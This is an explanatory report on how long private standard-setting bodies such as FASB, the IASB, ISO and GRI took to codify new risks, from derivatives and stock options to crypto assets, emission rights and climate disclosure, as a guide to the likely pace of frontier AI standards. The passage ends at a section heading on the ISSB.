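# How quickly private standard-setting bodies have absorbed new risks, and what that predicts for frontier AI

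## How a new risk becomes a written standard, and how to time it

Private standard-setting bodies are non-governmental organisations that write rules or guidance which others adopt by choice, by contract or because a law refers to them. Their texts cover matters such as how a bank reports a derivative or how a shop protects its customers' card numbers. A risk that is new to business is usually new to these bodies too, and years can pass between the first warnings and a text that a company can follow. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is a recent example. The time that accounting boards, ISO committees and industry councils needed for earlier risks is some evidence of how long they may need for frontier AI. Using that evidence requires knowing the steps between a warning and a binding rule, and measuring every case between the same points.

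### Who writes the standards

The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) reports that hundreds of private organisations write standards for information technology alone. They differ most in who votes on a standard and who can make others follow it.

In the United States, a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), writes the accounting rules for public companies. Its rules are binding because the state decided to rely on them. The securities regulator, the SEC, had treated FASB standards as authoritative since 1973, and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 set criteria for such a body, it confirmed that FASB met them (SEC 2003). The criteria include trustees who mostly come from outside the audit firms, and procedures for dealing promptly, by majority vote, with new accounting problems. Companies that file accounts with the SEC must follow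 FASB standards unless the SEC directs otherwise. The SEC kept its own power to write accounting rules and has rarely rejected one of FASB's.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a formal consensus body whose members are national standards organisations. It often works with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their European counterparts are CEN and CENELEC. ISO standards are not binding in themselves. Companies adopt them to satisfy customers, or because a government has cited them in a law or its purchasing terms.

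The payment-card companies American Express, Discover, JCB International, MasterCard and Visa founded the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006 and share its ownership and governance equally. Each company builds the council's PCI Data Security Standard into its own compliance programme. Each also decides who must comply, and the council does not enforce the standard (PCI Security Standards Council, 2012). Shops meet the standard as a condition of accepting the cards, whether or not any statute mentions it.

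The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) is a non-profit that sets standards for what organisations report about their effects on society and the environment. Its Global Sustainability Standards Board (GSSB) writes the standards, often through working groups with several kinds of stakeholder. GRI cannot require anyone to report.

### From a warning to a published text

The process usually starts outside the standard-setting body, when a regulator, an official inquiry or a professional association says publicly that a risk needs a rule. Procedures then vary, but the AI Standards Hub, a British information service, finds that every standards developer follows the same six broad stages, starting with a proposal and then drafting.

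Under the rulebook that ISO and IEC share (ISO/IEC, 2026), a national body, or another party with the right to do so, submits a proposal with a justification and at least an outline of the text. The committee's participating members have 12 weeks to vote, or eight if the chair shortens the ballot. The proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and at least four members (five in larger committees) must promise experts for the work. A proposal to address a new risk can therefore fail even if nobody opposes it, because too few countries have specialists to spare.

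A working group then writes and revises a draft until its members agree on it, a stage with no fixed length. The committee's members comment on the draft for eight to 16 weeks, and the chair judges whether there is consensus. Consensus means that no important interest keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue, which is less than unanimity, and the chair can record even sustained opposition and proceed. National bodies then have 12 weeks to vote on what ISO calls the enquiry draft. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the group then makes technical changes, a final six-week vote normally follows; otherwise the text goes straight to publication.

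The committee's comment period and the enquiry vote take 20 weeks in total at their default lengths, and a project has 36 months to reach the final ballot. Fixed consultation periods therefore account for little of the time a slow standard takes. Writing the text takes far longer, and so does answering the comments, because committees must answer every one.

FASB has fewer people to persuade. According to PwC's accounting podcast, the board votes to issue an exposure draft, staff summarise the comment letters for a public meeting, and the board reconsiders its proposals before voting on the final text. Such consultation and voting steps are known as due process. The GSSB's *Due Process Protocol* (2018) follows a similar order. Exposure drafts ordinarily stay open for comment for at least 60 days, and the board publishes the comments. After approving the final text, the board votes on whether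 the draft has changed so much that the public must have another chance to comment. According to GRI's *GSSB Due Process* page, a separate committee must be satisfied that the board followed its procedure before a standard can be published.

Some parts of this process are easier for outsiders to follow than others. The GSSB publishes its agenda papers and minutes, but its working groups meet in private. Access is currently disputed in Europe, where the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has asked the European Commission for more transparency in how EU standards for AI are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Closed procedures also make it harder to time a standard, because the dates of internal steps have to come from public records.

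### What a standard can require, and who checks

As a hypothetical example, three types of standard could address fires in warehouses that store lithium batteries. A disclosure standard would require the owner to report each year how many batteries the site held and how many fires it had. A management-system standard would require the owner to assess the fire risk, appoint a responsible manager and review the arrangements after every incident, but it would not limit the number of fires. A performance standard would require a particular result, such as sprinklers that confine a fire to one rack for an hour.

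GRI writes disclosure standards. ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for managing AI, is a management-system standard, under which an organisation shows that it can evaluate and reduce risks, document its data and communicate with partners. Some programmes combine types of standard. For AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the European Commission asked for standards on risk management and quality management as well as specifications for accuracy and robustness. Performance standards are probably the hardest to draft, because the drafters have to agree on a test and a threshold. A committee can finish a management-system standard while scientists still disagree about how to measure the risk.

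A risk is codified when a published standard sets requirements for it that someone can check a company against. A statement of principles or a glossary does not count, however widely companies endorse it.

Assurance is an independent check of a company's claims against a standard, and certification is one form of it. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), a chapter from a US Commerce Department agency's report on AI accountability, treats the financial audit as an obvious model. Management certifies its figures and internal controls, an independent professional examines both against a published standard, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the audit firms. In the payment card industry, the PCI Security Standards Council trains the assessors, while the card brands decide who must prove compliance and how, according to the council's *What is the involvement of the PCI SSC*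 (2013). A certificate's value depends on the form of the standard behind it. An auditor who certified the battery warehouse against the management-system version would have confirmed that the owner assessed the risk and appointed a manager, but not that the building was safe from fire.

### How EU law relies on private texts

The European Union has a formal procedure for giving a private text legal effect. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, or the telecommunications body ETSI, to write a standard, and names the legal requirements it should cover. The bodies' experts write the text, and Commission officials attend meetings only as observers. After publication, the Commission checks the standard against the law and, if the two match, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The text is then a harmonised standard with a presumption of conformity, which means authorities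 must presume that a product following it meets the legal requirements it covers unless they can prove otherwise. A company may instead demonstrate compliance another way, at its own expense and risk.

International standards do not qualify automatically. The Commission found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 differ from those of the quality management system the EU's AI Act requires, and requested a new standard. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the Commission announced the Official Journal reference for that standard, EN 18286, on 19 October 2026.

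### Three intervals

Suppose the warehouse fires began in January 2008. In March 2010 a national fire agency published a report concluding that storage companies needed a common rule. An ISO-style committee opened a preliminary study in March 2012, and its members approved a project in September 2013. They voted on an enquiry draft in September 2015 and published the standard in September 2016. In January 2018 a regulator began to require it.

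Recognition lag is the time from the first authoritative public statement that a risk needs a rule to the start of a standards project. In the invented case it was three years and six months, from March 2010 to September 2013. Drafting time runs from the start of the project to publication, and here it was three years. In-force lag runs from publication to the first date on which a law, regulator or contract obliges someone to comply, and here it was one year and four months. The whole process took seven years and ten months, and drafting took well under half of that.

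No law obliges anyone to follow harmonised standards, so by convention their in-force lag ends when the legal requirements they cover begin to apply. Lawmakers can move that date without changing the standard. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its rules for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products.

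### Why the start date decides the result

Anyone who asks how long the warehouse standard "took" can get five answers from the same history.

| Starting point | Date | Time to publication in September 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| First fires | January 2008 | 8 years 8 months |
| Fire agency calls for a rule | March 2010 | 6 years 6 months |
| Preliminary study opens | March 2012 | 4 years 6 months |
| Members approve the project | September 2013 | 3 years |
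| Vote on the enquiry draft | September 2015 | 1 year |

All five are accurate, so a body that wants to look quick can choose whichever gives the shortest time. ISO's planning chart measures from the date members approve the new project. Under the current ISO/IEC rules, a subject can spend up to 24 months before that as a preliminary work item, and those months don't count towards the official duration. The gap can be just as wide in Europe. CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee in June 2021, and the International Chamber of Commerce dates the Commission's request for AI Act standards to May 2023. Counting from the committee's creation instead of the request adds almost two years to the drafting time of every standard written under that request.

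Formal approval of the project is the best point from which to measure drafting time, because most bodies record it and it means roughly the same thing everywhere. Where records are sparse, the sum of recognition lag and drafting time is the safer figure, because moving the boundary between the two doesn't change it.

The sum still depends on the date of the first call for a rule, and hindsight can make that date too early. Someone who knows a standard exists can nearly always find an earlier memo that warned of the danger. It helps to count only a public statement that a rule is needed, made by an organisation with authority over the matter, though two careful people could still pick different statements.

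### The projects that never finish

Suppose a body starts ten projects on the same day. Five years later, it has published two standards after two years, two after three and two after four. Of the other four projects, two are still open and two have been cancelled. The six finished standards took a median of three years, and four of them appeared within that time. Across all ten projects, the median is four years, and only four in ten had produced a standard by the third anniversary. The figures for all ten are the ones that matter to someone starting a new project, who cannot know whether it will produce a standard.

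ISO's rules make the distortion worse. The office of the chief executive automatically cancels a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, a limit that can be extended once by up to 12 months. If a committee later revives the subject, the new project gets a new start date. A committee that cannot settle the technical issues in time may also publish a Technical Specification, a lesser document that needs fewer stages. ISO does not count time spent comparing test results between laboratories, so standards that depend on difficult measurements appear to have been developed faster than they were. As a result, the slowest subjects tend to drop out of ISO's record or appear to have taken less time than they did.

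Planned durations are no substitute for actual ones, because schedules can change. The committee behind ISO 7372, a directory of trade data elements, gave its revision 24 months from November 2023. ISO/TC 154's *change of development period for ISO 7372(UNTDED)* (2024) extended this to 36 months, with publication due in November 2026.

Some risks never get a standards project, so their recognition lag has not ended, and a list of cases compiled from published standards will omit them.

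## Accounting: derivatives, stock options, crypto assets and emission rights

Accounting boards vote on their agendas in public, so the subjects they turned down are on record along with the standards they finished. The cases here come from FASB and the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which writes the IFRS standards that listed companies use in the European Union and many other places. FASB took 19 months to write its rule on crypto assets and 12 years for its rule on derivatives. The IASB withdrew its only rule on emission rights in 2005 and has not replaced it.

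### How a subject reaches FASB's agenda

FASB keeps a research agenda and a technical agenda. The chair alone decides what the staff research. Only a project on the technical agenda can produce a standard, and a majority of the board must vote to add or remove one. FASB's report on its 2021 public consultation (FASB, 2022) lists three criteria for that vote: enough companies and investors must need a better rule, there must be a workable solution whose benefits probably justify its costs, and the board must be able to define the project's scope.

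A new risk tends to fail these tests. If few companies face it, the need is not pervasive, and if nobody has agreed how to measure it, there may be no workable solution yet. The board has some discretion because each criterion requires judgement, but its staff is limited. Between 13 April and 22 June 2022 it added three projects, on digital assets, environmental credits and software costs, and removed at least five. One of these was a review of goodwill, the amount a buyer pays for a company above the value of its identifiable assets. About a fifth of the respondents who commented on the wider agenda wanted the board to finish that review, but no investor called it a top priority.

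Jiang, Wang and Wangerin (2018), in *How does the FASB make decisions*, examined the reasons behind 211 standards that FASB issued between 1973 and 2014. The board's most frequent reason for taking on a project was to reduce diverse practices and inconsistent guidance, and more than half of the standards aimed to make companies' accounts easier to compare. This suggests that a project usually starts after companies have already adopted conflicting treatments. The board most often named the SEC, the accountants' professional body (the AICPA) and the large audit firms as having raised an issue. The sample contains only standards that FASB issued, so it cannot show how many requests failed or how long requests waited. Individual projects are a better guide to timing.

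The people on the board also affect what it proposes. Allen and Ramanna (2013), in *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting*, studied 149 FASB exposure drafts from 1973 to 2007, judging each by the large audit firms' comment letters. Board members with a background in financial services were more likely to propose drafts that the auditors considered relevant to investors but less reliable, partly because those members favoured fair value (current market value). They caution that the growth of the finance industry might explain both the appointments and the drafts.

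### Derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. In the 1980s companies recorded most assets at what they had paid for them. Many derivatives cost nothing to enter, so they could stay off the balance sheet even when a company stood to lose millions.

FASB opened a project on financial instruments in May 1986 and dealt with disclosure first. It published an exposure draft in 1987 but ended up requiring less disclosure than it had proposed. Statement 105, issued in March 1990, required companies to disclose the contract amounts of instruments that carried risks not shown on the balance sheet. Statement 107 added fair values in 1991, and Statement 119 added further detail on derivatives in 1994. All three required only disclosure, so a company could comply in the notes to its accounts without changing its reported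 profit.

Measurement was much harder. Suppose a company has a five-year, $100 million loan at a floating interest rate and wants predictable payments. It signs a swap, paying a bank a fixed 6% on $100 million and receiving the floating rate in return. If market rates then fall to 5%, the company must pay $1 million a year more than it would under a new swap, and the contract is worth about minus $4.3 million. Accounts based on cost would not show this loss, because the swap cost nothing to sign.

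Recording the swap at fair value creates a different distortion. The company would report a $4.3 million loss in the year that rates fell, although it will pay exactly the 6% it planned. Its future loan payments also fall, but accounts do not record interest that is not yet due, so nothing offsets the loss and the company looks as if it had taken a risk rather than removed one. Hedge accounting corrects for this by matching the derivative's gains and losses with those on whatever it protects. It also gives managers a way to cheat if they can call a losing bet a hedge after the event and so keep the loss out of profits. Many swaps were also private contracts without a quoted price, so someone had to estimate their value with a model.

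In January 1992 FASB began deliberating on how to account for derivatives and hedging, according to *Derivatives and Hedge Accounting* by Royall and Mellors. GAO testified in June 1994 that derivatives activity had reached at least $12.1 trillion by the end of 1992, and that 15 dealers handled most of the private trading in the United States. In April 1994 Procter & Gamble disclosed a pre-tax loss of $157 million on interest-rate swaps. That December, Orange County, California, filed for bankruptcy after losing about $1.6 billion on investments that depended on interest rates.

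Between those events, in May 1994, GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, published *Financial Derivatives* (1994), a review of the risks and of gaps in regulation. According to its follow-up *Financial Derivatives* report, GAO recommended that FASB issue comprehensive and consistent accounting and disclosure rules. According to the foreword to a monograph by Gastineau, Smith and Todd (2001), the mid-1990s losses prompted FASB to speed up. The final standard still took another four years. Royall and Mellors count more than 100 FASB meetings on the subject, two rounds of public comment and two congressional hearings. Members of Congress also proposed a bill to override the result.

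FASB issued Statement 133 in June 1998, requiring companies to carry every derivative at fair value, with special treatment for hedges they documented in advance and could show to be effective. In the swap example, the $4.3 million goes to a separate part of equity and moves into profit as each interest payment falls due, so the company reports interest at 6%. Any part of the swap's gain or loss that does not match the loan goes into profit at once. When a derivative protects the value of something already on the balance sheet, such as a fixed-rate bond, the company reports the changes in both through profit, where they roughly cancel.

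Earlier guidance covered only a few instruments, such as futures, and the Journal of Accountancy describes it as piecemeal and often inconsistent. In FAS 133, FASB instead defined a derivative by its features, including little or no initial payment, so the rule also applies to products not yet invented. FASB compromised on some of its original positions to produce the standard. According to GlobalCapital's *Overview of FAS 133*, FASB saw it as a step towards fair value for all financial instruments. Companies faced swings in reported earnings that might be unavoidable.

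The breadth of the rule made it hard to use. FASB's *Accounting for Derivative Instruments and Hedging Activities* (1998), the text of Statement 133, has 540 numbered paragraphs, of which 319 give the background and the board's reasoning. According to GlobalCapital's *Demystifying FAS 133*, FASB set up a Derivatives Implementation Group to answer questions, postponed the effective date to mid-2000 and made two rounds of substantive amendments.

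FASB took 12 years and one month to draft its derivatives standard, counting from the opening of the project in 1986. Hwang and Patouhas put the research and deliberation at six years, which fits a start in January 1992. FASB codified the disclosure of these risks sooner, in Statement 105, three years and ten months after the project opened. The in-force lag was two years, twice what FASB had planned. The recognition lag is harder to establish. GAO called for a rule eight years after the project opened, so that call cannot be the starting point, and any earlier call would only lengthen the total.

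### Stock options

A stock option gives an employee the right to buy the company's shares later at a price fixed when the option is granted, called the exercise price. Under a 1972 rule, companies calculated an option's cost as the share price on the day of the grant minus the exercise price. A company could therefore give an employee the right to buy 1,000 shares at the current price of $50, at any time in the next ten years, and record no cost, even though an investor would have paid a lot for the same right.

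The AICPA took up accounting for employee stock options in an issues paper in November 1982, and FASB opened a project in March 1984, a recognition lag of 16 months. FASB set the project aside in 1988 while it considered the broader question of how to distinguish debt from equity, and resumed it in 1992. In June 1993 it proposed that companies use an option-pricing model to estimate the fair value of options at the grant date, and deduct that value from profit over the years in which employees earned the options.

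FASB received more than 1,700 letters, most of them opposing the plan. Technology companies were prominent opponents because they paid many of their staff in options. They argued that standard pricing formulas suited tradable options that expired within months, whereas an employee's option could last ten years, could not be sold and lapsed if its holder left. They also argued that investors already saw the cost, since new shares dilute earnings per share, and that lower reported profits would make it harder for young companies to raise money. FASB replied that a company could adjust the model for early exercise and for staff who left. It accepted that the estimate would be imprecise but considered it better than zero, which was plainly wrong.

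The dispute moved to Congress, where in May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a non-binding resolution urging FASB to drop the proposal. Senator Joseph Lieberman, a leading opponent, later introduced a bill that would have made every new FASB standard subject to SEC approval. The board gave way in December 1994. Statement 123, issued in October 1995, encouraged companies to expense options but let them keep the 1972 method if they disclosed in a note what their profit would have been. FASB wrote in the standard that the debate had come to threaten private standard-setting itself. Almost every large company chose disclosure, and by early 2002 the well-known exceptions were Boeing and the supermarket chain Winn-Dixie.

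The collapses of the energy company Enron in December 2001 and the telecommunications company WorldCom the following July made it much harder to defend accounting that flattered companies' results. Options were a small part of either scandal, but companies such as Coca-Cola began to expense them voluntarily in 2002. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act funded FASB through fees on listed companies, so it no longer depended on voluntary contributions. FASB opened a new project in March 2003, and the IASB made expensing mandatory under its own standards in February 2004.

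Congress tried again in July 2004, when the House of Representatives voted 312 to 111 for a bill that would have limited expensing to options held by a company's top five executives. The Senate never voted on it, and FASB issued a revised Statement 123 in December 2004 that made expensing mandatory. The SEC then postponed the compliance date for listed companies to the first financial year beginning after 15 June 2005.

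FASB's first project on stock options took 11 years and seven months and ended in a disclosure rule. The second took 21 months and ended in the rule FASB had wanted in 1993, which made expensing mandatory. That rule was issued 20 years and nine months after the first project opened. The second project was fast partly because the technical work was already done and companies had been calculating the expense for the notes to their accounts since 1996. The rule took effect about six months after it was issued for companies whose financial year began in July 2005, and a year after for those that followed the calendar year.

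### Crypto assets

US accounting had no category for bitcoin, so companies treated it as an intangible asset, like a trademark. They wrote its value down when the price fell but could not write it back up. A company that bought one bitcoin at $30,000, then saw the price drop to $20,000 and climb to $60,000, still reported it at $20,000.

The Australian Accounting Standards Board argued in December 2016 that digital currencies needed their own standard. The Chamber of Digital Commerce, a US trade group, asked FASB for one in 2017. FASB declined that request and later ones, the last in October 2020, because too few companies held significant amounts. This followed the first agenda criterion and was a reasonable judgement at the time. In February 2021 the car maker Tesla disclosed that it had bought $1.5 billion of bitcoin, and other companies were buying too.

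The agenda consultation that year drew 522 responses, of which 445 dealt only with digital assets and asked for fair value accounting. But investors who commented on the wider agenda ranked digital assets sixth among their priorities, behind subjects such as cash-flow reporting. The chair opened a research project in December 2021, and the board voted to add a standards project on 11 May 2022.

The research had covered exchange-traded commodities as well as digital assets, but the board left commodities out of the project from the beginning. Compliance Week reported in October 2022 that the board had tentatively chosen fair value for the crypto assets within scope. The board published an exposure draft in March 2023 and the final standard, ASU 2023-08, on 13 December 2023.

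The final rule covers only interchangeable tokens, such as bitcoin, that exist on a blockchain and are secured by cryptography. The holder must have no claim on another asset, which excludes many stablecoins (tokens whose issuers promise to redeem them for ordinary money). The rule also excludes unique tokens, such as digital artworks, and tokens that the reporting company created. Companies must measure the assets it covers at fair value in every reporting period and include the change in profit.

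These exclusions removed most of what had made derivatives difficult. The main tokens trade around the clock on public markets, so companies can usually use a market price instead of building a model. There was also no hedging relationship to account for. The companies affected mostly wanted the change, because it let them report gains as well as losses. However, companies that hold the excluded assets must still use the older rules for them. The standard also does not address the dangers that attracted most attention while FASB was drafting it. A rule about the value of a company's bitcoin would not have prevented the failure of the crypto exchange FTX in November 2022, which left customers unable to withdraw their money.

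The recognition lag was five years and five months, counted from the Australian board's statement. Drafting took 19 months. The in-force lag was a year, since the rule applies to financial years beginning after 15 December 2024.

### Emission rights and environmental credits

When the European Union opened its carbon market in January 2005, governments gave companies most of their allowances free. Each allowance let a company emit one tonne of carbon dioxide, and after each year the company had to hand over enough allowances to cover its emissions. Companies needed to know whether a free allowance was an asset, and what they owed for emissions they had not yet covered.

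The IASB left emission rights to its interpretations committee, which explains how to apply existing standards but does not write new ones. The committee published a draft in May 2003 and the final interpretation, IFRIC 3, in December 2004. The existing standards it had to use did not fit together. One covered the allowances as intangible assets, another treated free allowances as government grants, and a third required companies to measure their obligation to surrender allowances at the current market price.

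Suppose a plant receives 500 free allowances when the price is $4. It emits 600 tonnes that year, and the price at year-end is $5. It is 100 allowances short and can buy them for $500. The table compares the loss it would report under IFRIC 3 with the loss under Topic 818, the standard FASB eventually wrote.

| | IFRIC 3 | FASB's Topic 818 |
|---|---|---|
| Expense for 600 tonnes of emissions | $3,000 | $500 |
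| Income from the 500 free allowances | $2,000 | None |
| Reported loss | $1,000 | $500 |
| Cash needed for the missing 100 | $500 | $500 |

Under IFRIC 3 the plant would report twice its real cost. Its free allowances had risen in value by $500, but that gain went into equity or stayed unrecorded until the plant surrendered them. The European Financial Reporting Advisory Group, which advises the European Commission on whether to adopt IASB rules, recommended against adopting IFRIC 3 in May 2005. The IASB withdrew it the following month. The board maintained that its interpretations committee had read the existing standards correctly but accepted that the results were unsatisfactory.

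IFRIC 3 took at least 19 months to write, about the same as ASU 2023-08. It applied to financial years beginning on or after 1 March 2005, three months after it was issued, but the IASB withdrew it before any company could complete a financial year under it.

The IASB and FASB later worked together on emissions trading, then set the subject aside at the end of 2010. US companies meanwhile borrowed from the rules for inventory, intangible assets or contingent liabilities, according to *FASB Publishes New Environmental Credit Standard* (Bramwell, 2026). *FASB to Review Accounting For Environmental Credit Programs* (Bramwell, 2022) reported that Paul Munter, the SEC's acting chief accountant, had recommended that FASB look at the subject. Respondents to the 2021 consultation also complained that practice varied. On 25 May 2022, two weeks after the crypto vote, FASB added a project on the subject.

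FASB's project on environmental credits moved more slowly. The board settled the scope only in October 2023, more than 16 months after opening the project, according to FASB's *Environmental Credits Project* (2024). It decided how to measure the obligation in January 2024 and authorised a draft that June. It published the exposure draft, *Environmental Credits and Environmental Credit Obligations (Topic 818)* (2024), on 17 December, with four months for comment. In August 2025, after discussing the responses, the board told its staff to prepare a final text, according to Plante Moran's *FASB proposal aims to clarify environmental credit accounting* (2025). FASB issued the standard on 19 May 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Green Credit, Carbon Offset Accounting Clarified by US Board* (2026) describes it as the first specific direction US companies have had on these credits.

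FASB avoided the mismatch in IFRIC 3 by linking the value of a company's obligation to the value of its credits. Deloitte's *FASB Issues Guidance on the Accounting for Environmental Credit Programs* (2026) explains that a company measures its obligation at the cost of the credits it already holds to settle it. It normally measures only the shortfall at market price, unless it plans to pay in cash or has already agreed a fixed price for the missing credits. Credits received for free usually have almost no recorded cost, so they add almost nothing to assets or liabilities.

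The treatment of voluntary credits was more contentious. A company that buys carbon offsets to meet its own climate target must expense them immediately, because FASB treats the credits as something the company has chosen to give up. A public promise to reach net zero does not normally create a liability, since the company owes nothing to anyone. CFO Dive reported that the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, called the standard a "missed opportunity" that penalises companies with voluntary commitments. Ford had also objected during the comment period. The standard does not cover how companies track their emissions or their progress towards net zero, which is a matter for climate disclosure.

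FASB took just under four years to draft Topic 818. Listed companies must apply it to financial years beginning after 15 December 2027, and others a year later, according to Journal of Accountancy's *FASB issues standard for clarifying environmental credit disclosures*. The in-force lag for listed companies is therefore about 19 months. Munter's recommendation preceded the project by only months, so measuring from it would make the recognition lag very short. However, the interpretations committee had published a draft rule for the same kind of allowance in May 2003, 19 years before FASB's vote. The 2003 date is the better starting point, because the accounting problem was public by then and an official body had tried to solve it.

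Outside the United States, companies still choose their own method of accounting for carbon allowances and credits. Eco-Business' *Carbon accounting's missing standard* summarises a study of 300 companies' annual reports, which found that firms trading them largely devise their own rules. The IASB's staff calls the schemes behind these allowances and credits pollutant pricing mechanisms, and the IASB's *Horizon scanning activities and feedback summary* separates compliance schemes, which governments run and companies must join, from voluntary ones. After its last agenda consultation, which ended in 2022, the board put the subject on a reserve list, to take up only if it had capacity.

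The IASB staff paper *Horizon-scanning activities and prioritisation considerations* (2025) sets out the arguments over whether to start a project on emission schemes. Some board members wanted to begin before the sums became large, because a standard takes years to write and companies settle into their own practices in the meantime. Others worried that the schemes were still changing and that an early rule might be obsolete within a few years. The staff found too little evidence that many companies were affected, but acknowledged that the effects could become material before a standard was ready. A full project would also have forced the board to slow or stop other work. IPE reported that the board voted on 29 January 2025 to defer the decision.

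The IASB has since delayed the decision further. In September 2025 it extended its current agenda period until 2028 so that it could consult at the same time as its sister board for sustainability reporting. In November it named four projects it could take up sooner if capacity became available, including pollutant pricing and crypto assets, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Pipeline projects* page. Companies that follow IFRS therefore still account for bitcoin under a 2019 committee decision that treats it as inventory or an intangible asset. IASB's *Work Plan―Update* (2026), a staff paper from June, lists 14 active projects and reports no room for another. If no capacity becomes available before the consultations end, about 23 years will have passed since IFRIC 3 before the IASB starts to draft a replacement.

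## Climate: from carbon accounting to IFRS S2

The IASB's sister board, the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), has worked much faster than the IASB did on carbon allowances. The IFRS Foundation, the parent organisation of both boards, announced the ISSB in November 2021. In June 2023 the ISSB published its first two standards, IFRS S1 on sustainability risks in general and IFRS S2 on climate. This speed is a little misleading because most of what went into IFRS S2 already existed. Companies had shared a common method for counting their emissions since 2001, and three other organisations had since worked out what a climate report might contain. Climate disclosure took about 20 months if counted from the ISSB's announcement, but 25 years if counted from the start of that earlier work.

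### Counting emissions

In the late 1990s a company that wanted to publish its greenhouse gas emissions had to choose its own method for calculating them. The World Resources Institute (WRI), an American environmental research organisation, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), a coalition of large companies, convened the Greenhouse Gas Protocol in 1998 to write a common method. According to GHG Protocol's *About Us*, the steering group included environmental organisations such as WWF and companies such as Shell, Norsk Hydro and Tokyo Electric. FMLink's *WRI, WBCSD release new reporting standard for greenhouse gas emissions* (2001) reports that more than 350 people worked on the text over three years. WRI and WBCSD released the standard in November 2001.

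No regulator had asked for a common method of carbon accounting. In WRI's *Greenhouse Gas Protocol*, a history of the project, one participant recalls little pressure from politicians or investors in the late 1990s. Companies joined voluntary programmes for reputational reasons, and their competitors followed to avoid being left behind. The recognition lag was close to zero because the organisations that wanted a common method wrote it themselves.

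The Protocol sorts a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as boilers and vans. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity, steam, heating or cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its value chain, from its suppliers' farms to the disposal of its products.

Suppose a bakery's vans burn 100,000 litres of diesel a year. Each litre releases about 2.7 kg of carbon dioxide, so its scope 1 emissions are 270 tonnes. It buys a million kilowatt-hours of electricity from a grid that emits 0.4 kg for each one, which makes 400 tonnes in scope 2. Scope 3 includes the emissions from growing its wheat and making its packaging. The bakery cannot measure those directly, so it multiplies the tonnes of flour it buys by an industry average and arrives at, say, 5,000 tonnes, which is both the largest figure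 and the least certain. The 400 tonnes in scope 2 are also the power station's scope 1 emissions, so adding up many companies' totals counts some of the same gas twice.

The method also gives companies a choice. If the bakery owns 40% of a mill and runs it, and the mill emits 1,000 tonnes, the bakery can comply by counting either 400 tonnes, based on its ownership share, or all 1,000, because it controls the operations.

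WRI and WBCSD published a revised edition in May 2004, with contributions from more than 500 experts. WBCSD (2004) described the standard as already the most widely used of its kind. Both editions made scope 3 reporting optional. A separate standard for these value-chain emissions, which are the hardest to measure, followed only in 2011, about ten years after the first edition. It came at the end of what GHG Protocol's *Looking Back on the Past Twelve Years* calls a 12-year programme.

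### Reports for the public and reports for investors

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol gave companies a way to count emissions but did not require them to publish anything. GRI started with reporting instead. It traces its origin to public anger over the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska. Bob Massie of CERES, a coalition that promoted environmental principles for companies, and Allen White of the Tellus Institute began work on a universal framework for environmental reporting as a way to hold companies to such principles. CERES and Tellus founded GRI in Boston in September 1997, with the involvement of the UN Environment Programme.

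GRI soon widened its scope to social, economic and governance matters. It published its first Guidelines in 2000, under three years after its foundation, and emissions were one of many topics to report. New versions followed in 2002, 2006 and 2013, and according to IAS Plus' *GRI — Global Reporting Initiative*, GRI replaced the guidelines with formal standards in 2016. For 16 years companies could follow only part of the guidelines and still call their report a GRI report, which made compliance hard to check.

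GRI writes standards for everyone a company affects, while the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), an American non-profit founded in 2011, wrote them for investors. SASB reasoned that sustainability matters affect profits differently in each industry, so each industry needs its own short list of metrics. The bakery would report the harm its water use does to a river under GRI, but SASB's standard for processed foods has it report what share of its ingredients comes from regions short of water, because a drought there could raise its costs.

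SASB took about seven years to produce its standards. It published provisional standards sector by sector, then issued a complete draft in October 2017. Companies and investors asked for more time, and IAS Plus' *SASB's Industry-specific Sustainability Accounting Disclosure Standards* records that the board extended the comment period by a month, to the end of January 2018. According to SASB (2018), the board approved standards for 77 industries in October 2018, after six years of research and consultation, and published them in November. The number of industries probably explains much of the time it took, since SASB had to decide for each one which facts could affect a company's results.

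### Climate as a financial risk

In December 2015 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), through which the large economies' central banks, finance ministries and regulators coordinate, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). The FSB asked the task force for voluntary recommendations that would serve lenders, insurers and investors. Michael Bloomberg chaired the task force, and its 32 members came from the private sector. *Recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures* (2017) came out 18 months after the task force was set up.

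The earlier texts mostly dealt with a company's effect on the climate, while the TCFD focused on how the climate, and policies to protect it, could affect the company. It wanted companies to describe who oversees these risks, how the risks affect strategy, how managers identify and handle them, and which metrics and targets they use. It also recommended scenario analysis, in which a company works out how its business would fare in several possible futures. The bakery might compare a future with a high carbon tax, in which its deliveries cost more, with a hotter one in which wheat harvests fail more often.

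This was a description, which companies could write well or badly. More than 4,000 organisations had declared their support by November 2022, according to TCFD, but this did not commit them to a full report. In its last count, in October 2023, the task force found that 58% of the companies it reviewed had disclosed in line with at least five of its 11 recommended disclosures for 2022, up from 18% for 2020. Only 4% had covered all 11. The recommendations therefore don't count as codification here, although regulators and later standard-setters copied their structure.

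The TCFD moved quickly partly because its recommendations were weak. Its members did not have to agree on thresholds or a method of calculation, and companies that disliked the recommendations could ignore them.

### Under twenty months at the ISSB

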